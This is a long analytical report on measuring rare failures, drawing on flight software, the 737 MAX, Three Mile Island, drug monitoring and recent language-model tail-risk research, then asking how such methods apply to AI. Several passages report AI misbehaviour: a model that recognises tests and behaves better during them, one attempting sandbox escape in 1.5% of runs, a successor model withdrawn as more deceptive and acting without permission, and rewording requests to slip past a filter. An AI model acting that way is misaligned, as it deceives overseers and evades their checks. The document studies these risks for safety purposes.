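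Testers who repeat the original test will eventually pass any system, even one that nobody repairs. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 1% chance of passing on each attempt. The same objection applies to an AI company that retrains a model after each failed test and runs the test again. Littlewood and Wright also leave out the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault. This matters more for a language model, because retraining can change its behaviour in areas unrelated to the original fault.

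Another approach is to combine several imperfect programs. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But different programmers may make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Rare joint failures are also as hard to observe as other rare failures, and a hundred-year test would probably not show one that happened once in ten million hours. A company that uses one language model to check another faces the same difficulty, especially if both learned from similar data.

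### Testing faster than people use the system

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Their flight-control system needs so much testing because it receives many inputs, and testing each one takes as long as real use. If a system receives few inputs and answers them quickly, testers can fit many years of use into a short test. For a system that receives one input a day and answers in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. For one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They do not expect this to help often, since systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check whether each answer is right.

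Language models partly fit the exception. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and a bad answer in a laboratory doesn't crash a plane. Three billion queries without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a billion. If the model normally handles a billion queries a day, the test would take about three days' worth of its usual computing. That is expensive, but it wouldn't take thousands of years.

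That test would still allow one failure a day. To show that failures are on average at least a thousand days apart, the developer would have to run three thousand days' worth of traffic, or about eight years' worth. The number of users doesn't change this, because a more popular system needs a lower failure rate and therefore a larger test.

Checking the answers is harder than generating them. If a person took one minute over each, three billion answers would take 25,000 working years. An automatic judge is faster but makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to examine. If it missed half the real failures, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result would double. Testing is also much slower for agents that carry out long tasks. Three billion one-hour tasks would take 10,000 copies of an agent 34 years.

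School mathematics avoids the problem of judging answers, because a program can mark them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how to measure very low failure rates. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some ten million queries with ordinary random testing. Kim and colleagues took nine word problems, varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each, and gave them to three small models. The failures clustered in particular versions. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue.

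Kim and colleagues used this pattern to estimate failure rates with fewer queries. Their method begins with random versions, finds which names and numbers cause failures, and tests those more often. It then corrects the final estimate for the extra testing of difficult cases. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer queries than random testing. It also showed that models that all answered more than 99.9% of questions correctly differed by up to 2.4 times in how often they failed.

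But the method can only target its sampling after it has found some failures. If the first rounds are clean, it keeps sampling at random. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to detect on their budget. So testers can use the method to measure a failure they have already seen, but they learn little from it when the record is completely clean. Also, people who ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions don't choose their words from a fixed list that a tester could work through.

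### Forecasting from tests that found nothing

Jones and colleagues get more information from clean tests by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a refusal in testing might still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. Researchers can estimate this by repeating the query thousands of times. Jones and colleagues mostly used a method that takes less computation, choosing one harmful answer and calculating the likelihood of that exact answer from the model's word probabilities.

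The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues estimated how fast this maximum grows using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, such as record floods. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They plotted each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. If the theory holds, these points lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the maximum for a larger number of queries.

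Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries, here by a third. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The original 1,000 tests would probably have produced no harmful answer.

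Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, then compared these with the results of simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because a developer who relies on them may release an unsafe model.

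The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 on the logarithmic scale that Jones and colleagues used. These results are for the single most dangerous query, not for how often the whole system fails. When they used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, the average error was a factor of about 20.

The largest deployments Jones and colleagues studied were about a thousand times the size of their tests. A billion uses is a million times as many as a thousand tests. They expect the line to continue that far, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries.

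A forecast based on one exact answer misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the probability of any answer that an automatic judge rated harmful. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

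Ten thousand attempts per request takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduced the number by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for how much less likely the original was to give the same answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

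They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the worst of 25 rewordings. A low probability for one wording therefore gives little assurance about the same request worded differently.

### Tests that differ from real use

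All these calculations assume that the test queries are a fair sample of real ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not test what happens when it fails. They note that attackers may change their queries to suit the model and that people find new uses for it. Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests, whereas a real deployment would include requests nobody had thought to test.

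For critical software, Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, which engineers enter through a special combination of inputs. In this mode the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records leave out maintenance because it isn't normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail, however many clean hours the supplier has recorded.

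Even a program's developers may not know which conditions matter. The developers of one moderately critical program assured its assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

More testing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one in 1,000 real queries is of a kind that the test set leaves out, and the chatbot fails on half of those. With a billion queries a day, it will fail on 500,000 of them, even if it has passed a trillion tests of the other kinds. An AI system that could recognise a test and behave better during it would also break the assumption, even if the test queries were identical to real ones.

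Ladkin and Littlewood also require that testers detect every failure. Testers can miss a language model's failure when the output looks fine, as when the model invents a plausible sentence in a medical record. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge makes mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might behave harmfully in ways the judge misses.

### What a clean record leaves open

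A record of harms in actual use doesn't depend on tests matching reality, but it often shows less than it seems to. The invented numbers gave an average of one poisoning every hundred days. At that rate, a hundred days would pass without a poisoning about 37% of the time, even if investigators traced every case. They would need about three hundred clean days to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. If the company replaces the model before then, the earlier clean days count only to the extent that the new model behaves like the old one.

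A lack of observed harm is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe at scale, but it is not evidence that the system is dangerous. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit of three in 1,000 applies to any failure the tests would have revealed, including a chatbot giving out poison recipes or answering everyone in Latin, so the limit gives no reason to expect either.

Treating such limits as estimates leads to bad decisions. A funder who did so would give the same probability to every failure that the same tests had not shown, and would then rank those failures by severity alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper limits to be cautious may backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all available information about how likely the event is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when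 someone combines several limits, as in a probabilistic risk assessment.

The opposite mistake is to treat the limit as a guarantee. Littlewood and Wright call it dangerously misleading to assume that a reactor system which has passed its test fails at most once in 1,000 demands. There is still a 1% chance that the true rate is higher, and the test result does not show how much higher.

The more rarely a suspected failure would occur, the weaker a clean test is as evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has a fault that appears once in 100 uses, and a 90% chance that it has no fault. After 1,000 clean tests, she should lower the 10% to about one in 200,000, because such a fault would almost certainly have appeared. If she instead suspects a fault that appears once in ten million uses, the same tests should lower her estimate only from 10% to 9.999%.

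A colleague who first gave the rare fault a 0.1% chance would also barely change his estimate. They would still disagree by a factor of about a hundred, and another thousand clean tests would not help. They would have to look at other evidence, such as whether anyone has produced the failure in a laboratory or recorded a precursor in use.

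## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine prepare for failures not yet seen

A drug company cannot test a new medicine on millions of volunteers before selling it, and a manufacturer cannot fly an airliner long enough to show that it almost never crashes. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine therefore need other evidence about rare failures. Aircraft designers rely mainly on analysing a known design, drug regulators rely more on monitoring what happens after approval, and nuclear regulators do a good deal of both.

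### Aviation: worse failures must be rarer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners in the United States. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers, the worse a failure's effects would be, the less often it may happen:

| Severity | Example of the effects | Highest tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
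| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion flight hours comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all such faults combined to cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each of them a hundredth of the allowance. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, so even this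 target rests partly on experience.

Nobody could confirm such a figure by testing, as Butler and Finelli found for flight software, and even a whole fleet's service would not be enough. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for thirty years, each for 3,000 hours a year. The fleet will fly 90 million hours, and a failure that occurs once in a billion hours has about a 9% chance of happening at all in that time.

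Design rules take the place of this impossible test. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that its failure is not catastrophic. Manufacturers duplicate important parts, keep them apart so that one failure does not cause another, and warn the crew when something breaks. They can then use failure rates they can measure to calculate how often several parts will fail together.

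For example, suppose an electrical generator fails once in 100,000 hours and has an equally reliable, independent backup. If the crew learns of either failure at once and can land soon, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion, which meets the target. But if the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics test it only every 100 hours, it will be out of order about 0.05% of the time, and the aircraft will lose both generators about five times in a billion hours. That is too often, so the manufacturer has to add a warning light or have mechanics test the backup every 20 hours.

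The FAA does not accept such a calculation by itself. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a result below one in a billion is not enough. Manufacturers must also treat several failures as a single failure unless they can show that the failures are independent, since parts may share a power supply or sensor, or be affected by the same maintenance error. For complicated software, the FAA also looks at how the developers specified, wrote and checked it, because methods meant for simpler systems might miss the developers' mistakes.

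Regulators can't usefully estimate the probability of some hazards. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and certain escape equipment from its probability calculations because evacuations happen in too many different ways for anyone to estimate their chances. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Regulators can therefore require safeguards before an accident without relying on the guessed probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor object to in safety policies.

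### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. A false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS.

Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate by mistake and classed this hazard as "major" in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, counteract it immediately and follow the procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. FAA guidance allowed this assumption, and Boeing used it for all its models.

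The classification mattered because the ban on single failures applies only to failures classified as catastrophic. If Boeing had assumed that some pilots would respond too late, it would have had to consider a more severe classification, and a design that relied on one sensor would have been much harder to justify.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the simulated stabiliser directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. The pilots therefore had to find the right procedure while dealing with several alarms that Boeing's test had left out.

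In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia experienced this fault. After several nose-down movements the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing he reported the warnings to an engineer. This flight was a precursor to the crash of the same aircraft on its next flight, when MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes. A different crew counteracted most of these movements, but the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

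The FAA issued emergency instructions to pilots in November 2018, and Boeing began to change the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people. Flight data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches to stop the motor but later turned it back on while struggling to keep the nose up. Boeing needed more than the 132 days between the two crashes to finish the new software.

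Boeing identified the right failure in the 737 MAX but was wrong about how crews would respond to it, so the case doesn't show that hazard analysis looks for the wrong failures. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, on the "gap" between the assumptions and what the crews did. The NTSB points out that the FAA and industry had already concluded in a joint study in 2002 that manufacturers needed better ways to predict how pilots respond to failures. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

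### Event trees and fault trees

Early reactor designers listed accidents they considered credible, such as a burst coolant pipe, and designed the plant to survive them, without calculating the chance of a disaster. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes repeated failed attempts to calculate that chance. In 1953 General Electric, which ran military reactors for the US government, proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. Its engineers could not think of all the possible chains and did not know the statistics, and its statisticians were unfamiliar with the reactors.

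In the mid-1960s, a contractor's estimates of the chance of a severe accident went as low as one in ten million billion per reactor per year. At that rate, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a severe accident. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not believe the results, and came to see that much of the error was in how the estimates treated failures with a common cause.

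In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with more data and better tools. The commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered whether they dared begin the study before they knew how to do it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and traces what might happen next, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one safeguard and works backwards to the broken parts or mistakes that could cause it. If several independent things must all go wrong, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is approximately right when they are small. The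 Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that the fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

Suppose a reactor springs a small leak once in 1,000 years, and either of two pumps can replace the lost water. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail once in a million demands.

But the same mechanic may have serviced both pumps incorrectly. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that also disables the other. The shared cause alone will stop both pumps once in 20,000 demands. Including the rare cases in which they fail separately at the same time, both pumps will fail in 51 of every million demands, about fifty times as often as the independent calculation gave. If the shared cause also disables a third pump of the same kind, adding that pump will leave the risk near one in 20,000,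 although the independent calculation would put it at one in a billion.

Multiplying the chance of a leak by the chance that both pumps fail implies reactor damage about once in 20 million years. But if operators misread their instruments after one leak in a hundred and switch off working pumps, that mistake alone would damage the reactor once in 100,000 years, about two hundred times as often. An analysis that left out this mistake would greatly underestimate the risk, even if its arithmetic were correct.

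### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. It found that accidents were more likely than most experts had believed but that most would do less damage. It also changed ideas about which accidents mattered. Designers had worried most about a large pipe breaking and draining the reactor quickly, but the study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk and that losing all electrical power was also important.

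The study's executive summary was much more confident than the evidence allowed. *Foundations of Safety Science* (Dekker, 2019) recounts how it compared a hundred nuclear plants favourably with other dangers, such as plane crashes. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the methods were valuable but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. According to Bartel, the committee also found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and that it had examined only two reactors, both running at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

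Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A cooling pump stopped and the backup pumps failed to supply water. A valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open and let coolant escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and they shut down pumps it needed. The containment building held almost all the radioactive material, and people living nearby did not receive a significant dose.

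The accident began with a small leak and grew worse through operator error. The study had identified both as important, which did a lot to restore interest in its methods. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". The study had also correctly predicted that the containment would hold in such an accident.

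But Rasmussen's team had not described the sequence of events at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread the situation and turned off the pumps. They had also analysed a different manufacturer's reactor. The accident therefore supported both the study's general conclusions and the Lewis committee's complaint about human error.

The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that an engineer at the reactors' manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but that no new instructions reached the operators before the accident.

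Finding a danger did not ensure a quick response, either. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study drew attention to the risk of a total loss of power, but the NRC did not issue a rule about it until 1988. People who cite lead times to argue for early research usually count the years it takes to invent a safeguard, but here regulation took thirteen years after the analysis was finished.

### Keeping count of near misses

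The Lewis committee recommended analysing near misses with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, and the Three Mile Island inquiry called for a systematic review of operating experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme that still does both. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plants must report certain events, and analysts screen out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, they take what went wrong as given and estimate the chance that other safeguards would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage.

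Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, but its two diesel generators start and the plant is unharmed. Using their model, the analysts might estimate a one in 1,000 chance that both generators would have failed, and a one in ten chance that the crew would then have failed to restore power in time. The chance of core damage was therefore one in 10,000. If one generator was already out for repair, and the other fails once in fifty attempts, the chance rises to one in 500. The plant is unharmed in both cases, but it has much less protection left in the second.

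The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally calls an event a precursor if it had at least a one in a million chance of leading to reactor core damage, and a *significant* precursor if the chance was at least one in 1,000. One NRC report counted 138 precursors in a decade. At the time, the latest significant one was in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. According to the NRC, the precursors of 2024 included several faults in emergency diesel generators, one caused by a failed gasket.

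A programme like this lets people learn from failures before anyone is hurt, so it falls between anticipation and learning from demonstrated harm. It still depends on the models, so analysts may give an event a low score if it is on a route to disaster that nobody has thought of. The NRC partly guards against this by letting experienced reviewers pick out events that fit none of its criteria, and by using what it learns to correct the models.

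### Medicine watches after approval

Drug companies cannot draw a fault tree for a side effect because no one has a complete list of the human body's parts. They still try to anticipate harm by testing a new drug on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, and usually on a few thousand before approval. Testing in stages limits how many people an unexpected effect can injure.

These trials are large enough to show whether a drug works but often too small to reveal rare side effects. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines from 1994 suggest giving the drug to about 1,500 people before approval, only about 100 of them for a year. If a side effect strikes one user in 10,000, a trial programme of that size has a 14% chance of including even one case. If five million people then take the drug, about 500 will suffer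 it. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, people with several illnesses and people who take other medicines, any of whom may react differently.

Regulators therefore keep collecting reports from doctors, patients and companies. In August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous blockage in which the bowel folds into itself, compared with one of about 4,600 who did not get it. Chance could easily have produced that difference, but the label mentioned the condition and officials watched for it.

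By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received fifteen reports of the blockage, and the government recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The companies that developed the next two vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants, enough to have a good chance of detecting a risk of that size. Monitoring later found a smaller risk with these vaccines too, but regulators kept them because they prevented far more illness than they caused.

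The system worked quickly because this condition is unusual and appeared soon after vaccination, but it works badly when a drug causes more cases of a common illness. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older painkiller, but the manufacturer, Merck, suggested that the older drug might protect the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among its users. A study led by an FDA scientist estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

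No doctor could tell which of these heart attacks Vioxx had caused, so individual reports were of little use. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for patterns that individual reports can miss. Medicine comes closer than aviation or nuclear power to starting from demonstrated harm, and its experience supports the complaint that someone has to look for harms in order to find them.

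### Challenger and Fukushima

A precursor is useful only if people treat it as a warning. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets after rubber rings failed to seal it.

NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that they grew more willing to accept the damage as the shuttles kept returning safely. The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold would stiffen the rings and recommended waiting for warmer weather. Their managers overruled them.

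The records of earlier flights supported the engineers. Rings had been damaged on all four launches with joints at 65°F (18°C) or colder, compared with three of the twenty warmer launches. In the discussion that night, people looked at the flights with damage but did not compare them with those without it. The forecast overnight temperatures were far below those of any previous launch.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Managers said about one in 100,000, and working engineers said about one in 100. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident could not justify the managers' figure, since by the rule of three they ruled out only disaster rates above about one in eight. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. It had used fault trees in the 1960s, but Bartel reports that it backed away from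 them because the results were so uncertain. That left NASA with no better estimate to compare with the managers' figure.

Sand deposits far inland showed that in 869 an enormous tsunami had struck the coast north of what is now Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast. In 2008 staff at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used this warning to calculate that a wave might reach 15.7 metres. The reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, and TEPCO had prepared them for a wave of less than 6 metres. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defences.

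On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The emergency generators had started after the earthquake, but the flood left only one of the thirteen supplying power, and the cores of three reactors melted. The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to this kind of danger, a common-cause failure and a long loss of power, in 1975. Japanese safety guidelines had said that designers need not consider a long blackout because they could expect power to be restored. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, because TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulators had known about the risks and put off acting on them.

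After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find a neglected warning. But nobody investigates warnings of disasters that never came, so these two cases cannot show how often such warnings are right. The geological evidence was also disputed at the time, and the earthquake was stronger than most Japanese seismologists had thought possible there. But TEPCO did not need to be sure the wave would come to justify moving some generators and electrical equipment to higher ground, which would have cost very little compared with the accident. The evidence about Challenger was stronger, and waiting for a warmer day would have cost even less.

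### Safety rules written after deaths

People who want to start from demonstrated harms can find plenty of support in the history of safety law. In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". It killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product's safety. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The following year, Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

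That law later helped prevent a much larger disaster. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where the company had given it to doctors for trials. Kelsey acted before anyone had demonstrated this harm, using a power that Congress had granted because of an earlier disaster. Thalidomide led Congress to pass stricter rules in 1962, and Britain set up its national system for reporting side effects in 1964.

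Aviation has a similar record. Experts had worried since at least 2002 about how pilots respond to multiple alarms, but the FAA revised its guidance only after the two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people and Congress had ordered changes. Nuclear power in the United States has done somewhat better, because its major reforms followed accidents that killed no members of the public. Bartel recounts that in 1975 a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators managed to shut the reactor down safely, and the fire led the NRC to change how it protects plants against fires.

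In this history, governments often acted only after a disaster, but that doesn't show they had to wait for one. A simple test on animals would have exposed the poison in the elixir. Rules made after deaths also attract more attention than the accidents that early analysis prevented, which nobody can count. Nor has anyone added up the money these industries spent guarding against failures that would never have happened.

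Anticipating failures depends on experience. Nuclear forecasters needed records of small failures to estimate the chance of large ones. General Electric's attempt in the 1950s failed partly because the company lacked usable data on failures. Rasmussen had more data, and a later NRC study that drew on fifteen more years of research and operation found that plants were safer than he had estimated.

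### Anticipation about a specified design

All this analysis applies to a particular system that somebody has already specified. To draw a fault tree, an analyst needs to know what the parts are, what each should do, how they connect and how often each fails. When a manufacturer shows the FAA that a failure is extremely improbable, the result covers aircraft built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures. A system's good record on another aircraft counts only if the manufacturer can show that the two systems and their operating conditions are similar. If the design changes, the manufacturer has to consider whether the old analysis still holds.

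Small changes to a product can make a large difference. Boeing first intended MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low ones. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the revised version in a simulator in 2016, and Boeing did not change the hazard's classification. In medicine, the FDA approves a particular product for particular uses and doses, and a closely related drug needs its own trials.

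Some of the research behind these judgements concerns more than one product. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC's head of research, Saul Levine, had begun trying to fill the gaps the Lewis committee had found. Studies of earthquakes, fires and human error followed, most of them beginning soon after the accident. They took years and produced methods that analysts could use at many plants. In that sense nuclear power had its own long-term programme, but the researchers already had working reactors to study, and analysts still had to apply each method to one plant at a time.

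## Whether those engineering methods work for AI

Nobody can specify a general-purpose AI model as fully as a reactor or an airliner, but some people in the AI industry want it to copy older industries. David Robinson, a safety lead who left OpenAI in October 2026, wrote that AI companies should work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe.

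### Six obstacles

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without a defined *operational envelope*, meaning the conditions in which it should work properly. A manufacturer designs an airliner to carry passengers between runways, within stated limits of speed, height and weather, but people use the same chatbot to write poems, check contracts and plan experiments.

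Fault trees also need a list of failures, such as a pump stopping or leaking. That list is harder to make for a language model, whose wrong answers can look right. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider classical probabilistic risk assessment a poor fit for language models unless someone adapts it heavily, because it assumes that analysts can identify most failures beforehand. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write that an AI system may also fail in new ways, for example by satisfying its goal in a way its designers never expected.

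Failure rates for AI are scarce. Engineers know how often generators break down, but a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. Khlaaf points out that hardware fails at random, while software fails because of a design fault that remains until someone changes the design. Testing therefore measures how often the tests trigger the fault. AI companies do have rates for some misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. To estimate a rate of disasters from that figure, someone would need to know how often such attempts succeed and what the model would do next.

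New versions also arrive too quickly for any one to build a long record. Less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the newer model was more deceptive and would continue tasks without asking permission. A good record for GPT-6 Astra would have been a misleading guide to how its successor behaved.

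People also attack AI systems. Suppose a filter stops 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. If each attempt is independent, someone who rewords a request 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They can then post the successful wording for others to use. Computer security analysts have long had methods for dealing with attackers, but Jackson and colleagues note that these methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. The methods do not cover an AI system that carries out the attack itself.

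Finally, there is no agreement on how much risk from AI is tolerable. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk and left the final decision to the company's leaders. By August 2026 OpenAI considered those rules outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By December its leaders had proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, as the Greek site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That proposal would establish when companies must prove their safeguards adequate, but not how much risk may remain.

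Some of these obstacles could disappear fairly soon. Governments could agree on a tolerable level of risk, and companies could publish more failure rates. A fixed list of uses is harder to achieve, because it would mean giving up general-purpose models, as Timnit Gebru recommends.

### Probabilistic risk assessment with wide bands

Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to keep the structure of probabilistic risk assessment without its precise figures. Their method has four main steps:

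1. Assessors look for hazards by going through a catalogue of the system's features: what it can do, what it knows about, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. They consider what could go wrong if the system is good at something and what could go wrong if it is bad at it.
2. They trace paths to harm, working forwards from the system's features and backwards from the harms.
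3. They put the likelihood and severity of each harm into broad bands, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000", and write down their evidence and assumptions.
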